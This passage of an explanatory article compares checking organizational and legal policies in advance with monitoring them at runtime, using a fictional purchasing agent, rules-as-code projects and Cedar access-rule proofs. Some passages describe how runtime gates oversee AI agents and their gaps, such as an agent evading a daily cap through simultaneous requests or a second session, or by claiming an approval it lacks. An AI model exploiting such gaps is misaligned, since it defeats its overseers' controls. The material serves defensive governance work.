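# Which Organizational and Legal Policies Can Be Checked in Advance and Which Need Runtime Monitoring

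## What it means to check a policy before, during or after an action

A policy is a rule or set of rules that determines which actions an organization allows, forbids or requires. Some policies come from outside the organization, such as statutes, regulations and contracts. Others are internal, such as a spending limit or a list of who may open which files. Policies also vary in how concrete they are. The GDPR, the European Union's privacy regulation, is more abstract than a company's own policy or a data-sharing agreement (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025, *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*). Companies and governments now do much of their work through software, so they would like software to check the rules as well.

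Compliance researchers usually sort policy checks by when they happen. *Why Do Banks Find Business Process Compliance So Challenging?* (2022), an Australian case study, uses the common division into design time, run time and after execution. A check before the action can prevent a breach, but it can't use facts that aren't known yet. An audit is a check made afterwards from a trace, the ordered record of what a system has done. Those facts are available by then, but it is too late to prevent a breach.

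AI agents have made the timing of policy checks matter more. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes a task described in ordinary language and carries it out by itself, with a language model deciding along the way which actions to take, in what order and how many. The agent acts through software tools, for example to query a database, send an email or make a payment. Programmers set the steps of conventional business software in advance, so an inspector can read them before the program runs, but an agent may take different steps when given the same task twice.

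### A purchasing agent under six rules

Suppose a company uses an agent of this kind for purchasing. The agent compares quotes, sends orders and works in the accounts system. The company is fictional and its figures are illustrative, but rules 2, 3 and 6 below adapt a procurement case in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026).

1. No account may both create vendors and approve payments.
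2. Orders go only to approved vendors.
3. Orders above 5,000 euros need recorded approval.
4. Orders to one vendor may not exceed 20,000 euros a day.
5. The company deletes a supplier contact's data within 30 days of a valid request.
6. The company treats its suppliers fairly.

Rule 1 is an old accounting safeguard. Someone with both powers could invent a vendor and then pay it. Each rule contains at least one predicate, a yes/no condition such as "the vendor is approved". Much of the difficulty in checking a rule depends on who can evaluate its predicates and when.

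### Four things people call checking in advance

Analysing the policy text means looking for faults in the rules themselves, without considering a particular case. Two rules may contradict each other, or a rule may have a condition that no request could meet. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a language for access rules called Cedar and a toolkit that does this kind of analysis. The toolkit turns the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for any request that would satisfy a formula. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing site where people may view their own photos and any public image. A programmer splits the one long rule into three simpler ones that look equivalent. The toolkit shows that the new set is stricter, because its last rule, which forbids access to private files, stops owners from opening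 their own private photos. In the purchasing company, the same analysis would show that a rule permitting approved orders above 5,000 euros has no effect if another rule forbids all orders of that size, since in Cedar a "forbid" always overrides a "permit".

Faults like these are common when a machine drafts the rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written customer-service policies into enforceable rules. The model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had confirmed who the user was. This included the two lookup tools needed to confirm it, so no conversation could have proceeded. Comparing the draft rules with the tool descriptions, without running anything, was enough to catch this. Based on such comparisons, the system repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and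 13% for a retailer.

Proving that a system's design obeys the policy takes more work. It requires a model of every step the system can take, and in what order, and a proof that no path through the model breaks the rule. If the company's ordering process sends every order above 5,000 euros through an approval step, one proof covers all future orders. But the proof is only about the model. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) presents a tool of this kind and states that every run is compliant if the company implements the process faithfully. Where human staff can choose which steps to take and when, monitoring and auditing require other methods. An agent that plans as it goes has much the same freedom. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that one tool verifies workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under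 a second, but that static methods assume a finite workflow written down beforehand.

These two activities are static checks. They finish before the system runs and use only the policy text, the configuration or a model of possible runs.

Deciding a single case is different because it requires the facts of that case. For example, an order for 6,200 euros that went out without approval broke rule 3, and a line of code can determine this once someone has supplied the facts. Van Binsbergen and colleagues, who design a language called eFLINT for writing norms as executable programs, divide the work into interpretation (what the norm means), qualification (what the facts of the case count as) and assessment (applying the interpreted norm to the qualified facts). They regard interpretation and qualification as subjective and open to dispute in court. Only assessment is mechanical, and only after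 people have written down the results of the other two. This is called checking in advance because the program exists in advance, but the program can't assess a real order until the order has been made.

A gate is a runtime check that allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces the general release, on 3 March 2026, of a gate for agents. It stands between the agent and its tools and evaluates each request against the company's rules. A gate acts in advance of the harm, but it is still a runtime check because it needs facts that exist only while the system runs. The gate that Yu and colleagues built takes those facts from tool results and from what the user writes, never from the agent's own claims, so an agent can't get an order through just by saying that a manager approved it.

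One product can check policies at several of these stages, which probably explains why people sometimes use the terms loosely. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service analyses draft rules for conditions that can never hold, allows or blocks live requests, and logs its decisions for auditors. A runtime monitor, which is a program that follows a running system's actions, doesn't always block them. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes between monitors that only flag a breach, monitors that let it happen and then repair the damage, and enforcement, which prevents it.

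### The facts each rule needs

Kaptein and colleagues list the information a runtime check may need: the agent's identity and registered details, the steps it has taken so far, the action it now proposes, and a shared record of what other agents have done. A rule that depends only on the agent's registered details needs to be checked just once, before work starts. Three of their eight sample policies are of this type, including one requiring that the agent's definition has not changed since the company registered it.

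| Rule | Facts needed | When they become known |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate powers | The permissions of every account | Before any order, from the configuration, and again after each change to it |
| 2. Approved vendors | The approved list; the vendor on the order | The list beforehand; the vendor when the agent proposes the order |
| 3. Approval above 5,000 euros | The amount; an approval that matches this order | The amount at the proposal; the approval from the trace, once someone has given it |
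| 4. Daily cap | The amount and vendor; all the day's other orders to that vendor | At the proposal, if the record covers every agent and every order still in progress |
| 5. Deletion | The date and validity of the request; whether any copy remains | After the request arrives; a breach only once 30 days have passed |
| 6. Fairness | No agreed list | Partly from a run of past decisions, and partly never without someone's judgement |

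On its plain reading, Rule 1 is easy to check in advance by listing the permissions and seeing whether any account has both powers. Yet *Why Do Banks Find Business Process Compliance So Challenging?* puts "segregation of duties" among the requirements that design-time checks cannot settle. Both can be right, because a company might let a manager hold both powers so long as she never uses both on the same vendor. Compliance can then be checked only from the trace, since the permissions don't show which powers she used on which vendor.

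Rules 3 and 4 depend on history. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so AWS built an extension, Dogwood, whose conditions can refer to earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* shows a rule that permits a sale of shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the past hour. A rule requiring approval for purchase orders would work the same way. However, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's automated analysis tools do not support these historical conditions. A company that enforces rule 3 this way at its gate therefore loses part of the static check on its policy text.

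The daily cap is hard to get right because "what the agent has spent so far" is ambiguous while orders are in progress. InfoQ relays an example from AWS in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a cap of $5,000. A rule that counts only completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that counts requests blocks the third. AWS's historical rules also count only within a single session, so an agent that opened a second session could order another 20,000 euros' worth from the same vendor. To hold the company to rule 4 as written, the gate would need one record across all sessions and agents.

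An agent breaks rule 5 by failing to act. If the data is still there on day 31, the rule has been broken, even though the agent never proposed an action that a gate could have blocked. (Without the deadline, the rule would be a liveness property, which no finite trace can show to be broken.) A monitor can count the days and send reminders, or start the deletion itself if it has the power to. Somebody must still decide whether the request was valid. AWS's historical conditions would not help much here, since they reach back at most 24 hours.

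Audits can also be inconclusive because facts are missing. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that checking a rule against a log can show that the system complied, that it broke the rule, or neither, because the log lacks a field the rule depends on. If the company's log records each order but not its amount, an auditor cannot tell from it which orders fell under rule 3, and nobody can add the amounts later. So audits also depend on choosing what to log before the system runs.

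The same rule can be checked both during and after an action if the record is good enough. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy written in two versions. One is in Python and runs inside the agent's working loop, and the other is in Rego, a policy language that an outside auditor can run on the stored trace. The two versions gave the same verdicts on all 720 test traces.

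### Decidable and determinate

A question is decidable if some procedure answers it for every input and always finishes. A rule is determinate if its meaning is clear enough that competent readers, given the same facts, apply it the same way. People often use "clear" for both properties, but either can occur without the other.

A programmer might encode "fairly" in rule 6 as "no supplier receives more than 40% of the year's orders". That rule is decidable, and a spreadsheet could check it. But if one supplier offers the best price on every quote and the gate cuts it off at 40%, sensible people will disagree about whether the cutoff is unfair to that supplier or fair to its competitors. The company has a precise rule about percentages, but "fairly" is still open to interpretation, which legal theorists call open texture. Koch accordingly rates a similar requirement, that supplier ranking stay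 fair, explainable and contestable, as a poor candidate for a runtime rule, and assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audit and human review.

A stricter version of rule 3 would be that no order above 5,000 euros ever goes out without approval, whatever the agent does. This is easy to understand, but proving that a system obeys it means covering every situation the system could get into. Thirty open orders, each of which may be drafted, approved, sent or paid, make 4<sup>30</sup> combinations, more than a billion billion, even without considering the amounts. Computer scientists call this state explosion. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024) notes that rules about data make it worse, because verification might have to try the process with every possible value, and gives this as a reason to monitor live runs instead. Good methods avoid listing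 the combinations one by one and often succeed, but according to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems can handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions.

A finite problem of this kind is decidable, but solving it takes a lot of computation. Some simple rules are undecidable. Every script either follows or breaks the rule "The agent may run only scripts that eventually stop", but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine which for every script.

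The remedies differ too. When computation is the obstacle, engineers can find a better algorithm or restrict what the rules may express. *Cedar* (2024) describes a language that takes the second approach, deliberately limited so that a solver can settle questions about its policies. Someone has to define "fairly", because a solver can't determine what the company means by it. Dantas and colleagues warn that a checker working from a mistaken specification can approve an unsafe plan, so a proof based on the wrong definition is arguably worse than none.

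### Four views

People disagree about how many real rules resemble rule 1 and how many resemble rule 6. Advocates of writing law as code, and engineers who prove access rules correct before use, hold that much of a policy can be settled before anything runs if it is written precisely enough. Researchers on runtime enforcement reply that many rules depend on what a system has already done, so a monitor must check them as the system acts. Legal theorists argue that certain terms can be applied only when a person judges the case at hand, and that encoding them early just hides the judgement. Koch and others who have recently proposed methods prefer to test each rule separately to find the point at which a check can work.

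## The case for writing law as code

Much statute law consists of definitions. A nationality act defines who is a citizen, and a benefits act defines which households get how much. Advocates of coded law argue that such a statute already describes a calculation from facts to a result. If a government publishes it only as prose, every agency and company has to rebuild the calculation for itself, and their versions will not all match.

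### A statute as a logic program

In the best-known early attempt, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of rules of the form "A if B and C" (*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, 1986). They chose the Act partly because it was new and had no case law yet, so there was little to encode besides the text.

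The first clause deals with people born in the United Kingdom once the Act was in force. As a rule, it becomes roughly this:

> X acquires citizenship under section 1(1) on date D if X was born in the UK on D, D is on or after 1 January 1983, and at least one parent was then a citizen or settled in the UK.

The first draft of this rule concluded that X is a citizen. But section 1(3) lets certain children register if they are not already citizens under 1(1) or 1(2), so the program also had to record the section under which X became a citizen and the date. The team revised earlier rules many times for reasons like this, and saw no alternative to trial and error when translating an existing law. Still, a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without legal help. The full translation had about 500 rules, and the team ran about 150 of them on a microcomputer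 with 128 kilobytes of memory.

The program answers a question by working backwards from the conclusion to its conditions, prompting the user for whatever it cannot derive. In the published example, the question is whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts for Peter's date and place of birth and his father's name, and then for the father's status on the day before the Act took effect. It concludes that Peter was a citizen under section 1(1). The user can type "why" to see the reason for a prompt, or "how" to see the rules behind the answer.

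Besides dates, the user had to answer questions such as whether Peter's father had a right of abode under an earlier immigration act, which may take an expert. The Act also contains vague phrases such as "good character". The program assumes these conditions are met and qualifies its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Where the Act lets a minister relax a requirement, the team wrote a second rule with the extra condition that the minister has decided to do so. The program can complete its calculation in both cases, but a person still has to make the judgement.

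Section 1(2) was also hard to translate into logic. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", but Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If the parents are unknown, a simple translation therefore concludes that they did not qualify and denies the child citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act intends. The team avoided this by asking about the parents' status only once both had been identified. They also found a gap in the law itself, without needing a real child's case to reveal it. The Act has no provision for withdrawing citizenship if the parents are later found and do not qualify.

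Sergot and colleagues thought organizations' internal rules have the same character as legislation, and gave airline refunds and bank charges as examples. The purchasing company's rule 3 would be easy to write in their style: an order may go out if it is for 5,000 euros or less, or if a recorded approval matches it.

### One official version

The large organizations that run tax and benefit systems never widely adopted logic programs of this kind. The idea returned in 2018 with Better Rules, a New Zealand government programme whose team coined the term "rules as code". *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), an OECD working paper, defines the term as the idea that governments should publish an official version of their rules that computers can use, alongside the version people read. At present, lawyers draft a rule, a parliament adopts it, and then each agency and business translates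 it into software separately, and each could get the rule wrong.

The movement's more ambitious proposal is to write the prose and the code together, before the rule becomes law. Parnaby and Bennett Moses, in *Rules as Code*, explain that drafters could then use the code to test the prose for inconsistencies and try out the policy's effects while the policy is still easy to change. They report that test cases in New Zealand revealed plain inconsistencies between certain laws and how the government was carrying them out. They would also like a public record of the steps the code took in each decision, so people know what to appeal against.

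Many of these projects use OpenFisca, an open-source platform from France. Programmers write tax and benefit rules in it, and other software can send it the facts of a case and get back a calculated result. Falamaki and Kazi, presenting the New South Wales version in *Rules as Code*, argued that every computer system that deals with rules has to code them anyway, so the government might as well do it once, publish the result and test it openly.

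Some lawyers worry that writing law as code would crowd out practical reasoning and discretion. Burton Crawford (2025), in *Rules as code, the rule of law, and the problem of complex legislation*, takes the worry seriously but replies that legislation is already so complex and prescriptive that few people can engage with it in that way. On this view, the realistic alternative to official code is unofficial code that nobody outside the agency can read.

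### A general rule and its exceptions

In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) call tax and benefit laws "algorithms in disguise" and present a programming language made for them. They regard the software that implements such laws as critical because families depend on it. One failed attempt to modernize French military pay, which involves 174 bonuses and supplements, left some military spouses with a 3-cent paycheck.

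Statutes are awkward to program because they usually state the general case first and change it later. Under section 121 of the US tax code, people who sell their main home can exclude the profit from their taxable income if they owned it and lived in it for long enough. The next paragraph caps the exclusion at $250,000. A later one raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another denies the exclusion to anyone who used it in the previous two years.

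Catala handles this with default logic, a logic in which a conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it. Each amount in a Catala program has the underlying form

⟨e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub> | p :- c⟩

where the e's are exceptions, p is the condition of the general rule and c is its result. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, its result stands. If two or more apply, the program stops with a conflict error. If none applies, the result is c when p is true, and empty when p is false.

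An invented child benefit law has three sentences: "A family with a dependent child receives 150 euros a month. If its income is above 80,000 euros a year, the amount is 75 euros. If it lives in an overseas territory, the amount is 180 euros." Suppose a programmer codes this word for word, with the second and third sentences as exceptions to the first.

| Family | What applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
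| Child, mainland, income 40,000 | General rule | 150 euros |
| Child, mainland, income 90,000 | Income exception | 75 euros |
| Child, overseas, income 40,000 | Overseas exception | 180 euros |
| Child, overseas, income 90,000 | Both exceptions | Conflict error |
| No child, mainland, income 40,000 | Nothing | Empty |
| No child, mainland, income 90,000 | Income exception | 75 euros |

The conflict in the fourth row is an unresolved question about the benefit itself. The family gets 180 euros if the overseas rule is an exception to the income rule, and 75 euros if the income rule is an exception to the overseas rule. Catala can express either, since exceptions can have their own exceptions, but the three sentences don't establish which is right, so someone with authority over the benefit has to decide.

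French family benefits have a similar provision, which exempts families with one child in overseas territories from the income cap. Merigoux and colleagues coded the whole benefit and found no difference between their program and the official simulator. They discovered that the OpenFisca code omitted this provision only when they read through that code, and its maintainers then corrected the omission.

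The last row of the table is worse than a conflict because nothing visibly goes wrong. Catala checks the exceptions before checking whether the general rule applies, so a well-off family without children gets 75 euros a month. The programmer should have repeated the condition about having a child in each exception.

### Before the first case arrives

Catala's compiler, the program that turns Catala text into runnable code, rejects circular definitions, in which one amount depends on a second that depends on the first. The language also leaves out general recursion, on the ground that statutes don't use it. But the compiler accepts overlapping exceptions, so a conflict between them would normally appear only when a family that was both well-off and overseas applied.

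*CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that looks for such families in advance. It runs the program on one made-up case and records the result of each condition. Then it uses a solver to find a new case in which one of the conditions has a different result, and repeats. Starting from the first family in the table, it could reach the fourth by flipping the income condition and then the overseas condition. The tool reports both conflicts and missing cases. On the French housing benefits, which take up 19,655 lines of Catala including the text of the law, it generated 186,390 tests in under seven hours of computing time.

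A search like this wouldn't flag the childless family with 75 euros, because the program returns an answer for that family without raising an error. Test households can catch this kind of mistake if someone who knows the policy has written down what each household should get.

Test households can also show the effects of an amendment. Suppose a minister wants to lower the income threshold from 80,000 to 70,000 euros. Running the old and new versions on the same households shows that a mainland family with one child and an income of 75,000 euros would drop from 150 to 75 euros a month. Mohun and Roberts count this kind of modelling among the main benefits of coded rules. The comparison shows the direct effect on payments, but the total cost also depends on how many such families there are.

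All of this is static checking, and it needs no real applicant. Paying a real family requires facts about that family, and the program will still calculate an amount if those facts are false. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, considers tax software the clearest success of coded law so far. Its inputs are mostly numbers that other systems already hold in digital form, and each can be traced to a document. Illegal outcomes still occur, but mostly because people misdescribe their affairs when assigning them to accounting categories. The inputs to a nationality program are harder to establish, since whether someone was "settled" in the UK in 1983 is not a figure that can be copied from a payslip.

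### Government use and machine drafting

Coded law is in official use, but on a modest scale. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that France's public finance administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law, and that Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018. New South Wales coded a regulation on community gaming in 2020, and the state's consumer regulator built a compliance tool on the code. GovCMS, the Australian government's web platform, has run a pilot with federal agencies and is now moving it into production. Most other projects are still pilots and concern benefit eligibility or tax calculation. Blycha and colleagues warn that they may have missed some projects or understated how far others have progressed.

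Writing law as code has spread slowly partly because of the time and money it takes. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15% of section 121 of the US tax code. They still thought a small team could encode the whole tax code in a few years. Direct File, the US tax agency's filing software, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build.

Language models may change this. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) suggested that as models improve, "entire legal systems could be distilled into programmatic logic". The best evidence so far is in *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), which had models write programs from US tax forms and their instructions, then tested the programs on returns that certified accountants had prepared. GPT-6 got 38% of the returns right when it worked them out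 directly, or 66% with web search. The program it wrote got 95% right, and 100% after the model had corrected it against a separate set of sample returns.

That result strongly supports the rules-as-code view, because the same model did far better when it wrote the rules down once than when it reasoned afresh about each taxpayer. The sample returns also helped a great deal, with Claude Opus 5.5 rising from 52.5% to 95% when it could run its program on them and fix the errors. It reached only 85% with the more elaborate method that Han and colleagues designed, which repairs the program one cell of the form at a time. So getting good test cases may be harder than finding a clever way to use them.

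Tax forms are an easy target, however. Officials have already turned the statute into numbered steps for ordinary taxpayers, and each year's form gathers up the changes. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, worked from the law itself, coding by hand the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized. He compared the results with what listed firms had stated in their annual reports, 10,901 yearly statements in all. His rule agreed with 83–86% of them. Adding a single transitional provision, which let some firms keep their old status until 31 March 2018, raised this to 89–90%. The provision isn't in the main text of the law at all. It stands in an addendum to an amendment, where a programmer or a model could easily overlook it. (The firms' statements may contain errors of their own, so full agreement would not be the right target.)

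### Limits the movement accepts

Few advocates want to code everything. Parnaby and Bennett Moses, writing in Australia, argue that only prescriptive rules, whose inputs lead to definite outcomes, translate readily into code. They would leave "black spots" in the code where a human official makes discretionary decisions, much as the nationality program did for the minister's discretion. Jersey LDO, the island's legislative drafting office, takes a broader view of coding. Its spectrum runs from a computer picking out the if-then structure of a provision to help a human reader, to a program carrying out the law by itself, for example by paying a benefit into someone's account. Even a discretionary provision has an if-then structure that a computer could display, so the first use suits much more law than the second.

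Mohun and Roberts list the legal status of the coded version as unresolved, along with how to find and correct its errors. If the code and the prose disagree about the well-off overseas family, an official needs to know which one is the law. People who carefully encode the same text often disagree about its meaning, and even lawyers find it hard to check the code against the text. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students a piece of Catala with one comparison sign deliberately reversed. After a short briefing, seven said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging for students who had never programmed, but it would be a poor rate for official review.

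Bae gives an example of how much a rule can depend on the part that nobody can code. German hospitals need a minimum number of cases before they may perform certain procedures. Checking the minimum is simple arithmetic, but the insurers who decide on entitlement also apply a standard of "justified substantial doubts", which Bae could not encode. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were entitled anyway rose from 34% to 64%. A program that checked only the case numbers would have denied entitlement to all of them.

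## The case for proving access rules correct before use

Access rules determine who may do what to which resource, such as which clerk may open a file or which account may approve a payment. They are easier to check than most statutes because they usually depend on facts in the company's own records, such as an account's department or a file's owner. Engineers who work on them therefore want a proof that covers every possible request, rather than just a good set of test cases.

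Many companies write access rules into the application's own code. *Cedar*, most of whose authors work at AWS, describes a to-do list program that refuses a request unless the user is an administrator, the list's owner, or one of its readers or editors. A programmer could easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, and such mistakes account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023. An auditor would also have to read the program to learn the rules. With a policy language, the company keeps its rules in separate files, which the application checks to decide each request.

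Policy languages usually support two styles of rule. A role-based rule grants a permission to a group, as in "members of Approvers may approve payments". An attribute-based rule compares facts about the user, the resource or the circumstances, as in "a user may edit any list whose owner field names that user". The purchasing company's Rule 1 is role-based. Rule 2 needs an attribute that records whether each vendor is approved.

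### Can a right ever leak?

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked what can be proved about permissions that change over time. Their model is a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or process has over the object. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are in the table, then enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. For instance, one command lets the owner of a file give anyone else the right to read it.

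They call a starting table "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can ever put that right in a cell that lacked it. If Sam lets Joe read a file, Sam would like to know whether the right could travel on to a stranger. (Sam has to leave trusted users out of the table first, himself included. Otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe", because an owner can always give the right away.)

No program can answer this question for every system. The proof shows that a permission table can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each tape cell becomes a user, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that this user has over itself. Only the user at the machine's current position also has a right over itself that stands for the machine's current state. Each user "owns" the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Every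 move of the machine becomes a command that replaces the old symbol and state with the new ones, and creates another user if the machine moves past the last cell it has used. The right that stands for the machine's final state then leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no program can predict that for every machine.

Choosing a different program for each system doesn't help either, because Harrison and colleagues show that for one particular set of commands, no program gives the right answer on every starting table.

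The question becomes decidable if each command may perform only a single operation, but that rules out even an ordinary "create file" command, which must both create the file and assign it an owner. Tripunitara and Li later corrected a faulty assumption in a proof about this case, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything. This is more realistic, since real computers can hold only so many files, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means that known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. The question stays undecidable if rights can be added but never deleted, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a more encouraging result from the same year, a specific system in which the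 question can be settled in time proportional to the system's size.

Harrison and colleagues thought their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems. Those people would just have to work on restricted systems or on one system at a time.

Harrison and colleagues' "safety" differs from a safety property, which is a requirement whose every breach shows up at a definite point in a trace and cannot be undone by later events. "This right never reaches a new user" is a safety property, so a monitor that read every command would detect a breach as soon as it occurred. But Harrison and colleagues asked whether a breach could ever occur, and a log of past commands isn't enough to determine that.

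### Keeping the language weak

Cedar's designers left out general loops and side effects, so evaluation always finishes and the order of the rules makes no difference. A rule can test whether an account is in a group, but it can't run an arbitrary search through the company's data.

Cedar's analysis also solves an easier problem than the one Harrison and colleagues studied. It takes the rules as fixed and considers every arrangement of the data that the declared types permit, without working out which groups and records a series of commands could produce. A proof therefore holds however the data came about, but the analysis may flag a situation that the company's procedures would never allow.

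Cedar groups can contain other groups, but no group may contain itself, directly or indirectly. Without this restriction, the solver may report a problem that arises only when Team A and Team B contain each other. Stating the restriction for all possible groups would make the problem undecidable again, and the solver might never finish. *Cedar* shows that it is enough to state it for the finitely many accounts and groups that the rules refer to.

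### Rule 1, step by step

Rule 1 is that no account may both create vendors and approve payments. Suppose the company has written these two Cedar rules:

```
permit (principal in Group::"VendorManagers",
        action == Action::"createVendor", resource);

permit (principal in Group::"Approvers",
        action == Action::"approvePayment", resource);
```

In Cedar, the "principal" is whoever makes the request. The company also writes a schema, which declares the types of things (accounts, groups, vendors, payments), the fields each type has and the actions that apply to it. A program called the validator uses the schema to reject rules with errors such as a reference to a field that doesn't exist.

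Each Cedar request involves one action, but rule 1 is about two. The company can restate it as a limit on payment approval, and write the limit in Cedar too:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"approvePayment", resource)
unless { principal in Group::"VendorManagers" };
```

This third rule is used only for checking and never decides a real request. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rule a ceiling, because the real rules must not allow anything it denies.

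Next, a compiler translates both sides into logic. A request gets through if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, which gives the formula

allowed = (p<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ p<sub>n</sub>) ∧ ¬(f<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ f<sub>m</sub>)

where the p's are the conditions of the permit rules, the f's are those of the forbid rules, and ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". Let A stand for "the account is in Approvers" and V for "the account is in VendorManagers". For payment approvals, the company's rules reduce to A and the ceiling reduces to ¬V. The solver then looks for a request that the rules allow and the ceiling denies:

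A ∧ ¬(¬V), which is the same as A ∧ V

Nothing prevents an account from belonging to both Approvers and VendorManagers, so the solver finds a solution, and the tool turns it into a concrete counterexample, perhaps an account called Kim that is in both groups. The counterexample might instead put Kim in Approvers alone and make Approvers a subgroup of VendorManagers. Someone reading the member lists could easily miss this indirect membership.

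The company responds by adding a rule that forbids members of VendorManagers to approve payments. The rules now reduce to A ∧ ¬V, so the solver checks (A ∧ ¬V) ∧ V, which is a contradiction. It finds no solution, which proves that no account in VendorManagers can approve payments, however the groups are arranged.

The same method compares two versions of a policy. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) uses formulas to define two versions as equivalent if neither allows a request that the other denies. Here the old version lets Kim approve a payment and the new one doesn't, but the solver finds no request that only the new version allows. So the change removed the permission it was meant to remove and didn't add any by accident.

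The simpler check of rule 1, listing every account's permissions, covers only the accounts the company has today and goes out of date whenever someone joins a group. The proof stays valid through such changes because the forbid rule would stop Kim at the moment of the request. But the company has to repeat the analysis when the rules change and keep the ceiling up to date. Suppose it later lets a new Onboarding group create vendors. The rules would still pass the check because the ceiling mentions only VendorManagers, but an account in both Onboarding and Approvers would have both powers. A better check would work out from the rules themselves who can create vendors, and AWS released the compiler partly so that others could build their own checks.

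### Checking the checker

A mistake in the translation could make the tool "prove" something false. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) therefore wrote the compiler in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs, and proved that the analyses built on it are sound and complete. Soundness means that when the tool reports that a property holds, it holds for every well-formed request, and completeness means that every counterexample is real. The proofs took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the tools, and caught subtle bugs. They don't cover the solver, so users have to trust it.

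After that groundwork was done, writing five analyses for an AWS service and proving them correct took one working day. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight sets of example rules published by Cedar's developers. The tool typically solved a query in less than 40 milliseconds, and it found likely mistakes in three of the eight sets, such as a rule that had no effect because another already covered it.

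### XACML and Rego

Researchers have been checking access policies in this way for about two decades, as *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) notes, and much of the early work was on XACML, an older standard for writing access rules in XML. XACML rules can combine in many ways, and administrators find it hard to see their overall effect (*Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming* (2015)).

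The tools for XACML handle only parts of the language. Margrave compares two versions of a policy and highlights the differences, but according to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023), it can't handle complex conditions, rules that depend on each other, or requests with several subjects. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) adds that Margrave doesn't support many of XACML's methods for resolving conflicts between rules, and finds that solvers of the kind Cedar uses scale much better. Another early tool, by Hughes and Bultan, searched only up to a fixed size, so it could miss violations that appear only in larger examples.

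These tools also need a finished policy. If the purchasing company hadn't yet decided whether managers may approve payments, it would have to check each option separately. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) proposes a way to look for properties that will hold however the open decisions turn out.

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose program that evaluates rules against structured data and returns decisions to other software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical rule that allows access to sensitive data only if the user has logged in with a second factor, the device is up to date, the user's role is on the resource's list, and the time is within business hours. A solver could handle a rule this simple written in almost any language.

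But Rego allows much more than this. Rule writers can define their own ways of combining rules, and the language has no built-in notion of "allow" or "deny". It builds on a logic language called Datalog, and no procedure can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. *Cedar* concludes that a general analyser for Rego would be difficult to build. The paper promotes a competing language, but the mathematical result doesn't depend on that. A company can still test its Rego rules on examples, or analyse them if they stay within a simple part of the language.

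Flexibility evidently matters to many users. Open Policy Agent has "graduated" status, the highest level, at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure software. CNCF accepted Cedar only in October 2025, at the entry level. Rego is several years older, which probably explains part of the difference.

### A billion checks a day

The largest known use of this kind of analysis is at Amazon. AWS customers use a language called IAM, which is simpler than Cedar, to write rules about who may access their files and servers. A tool called Zelkova translates these rules into formulas and passes them to several solvers.

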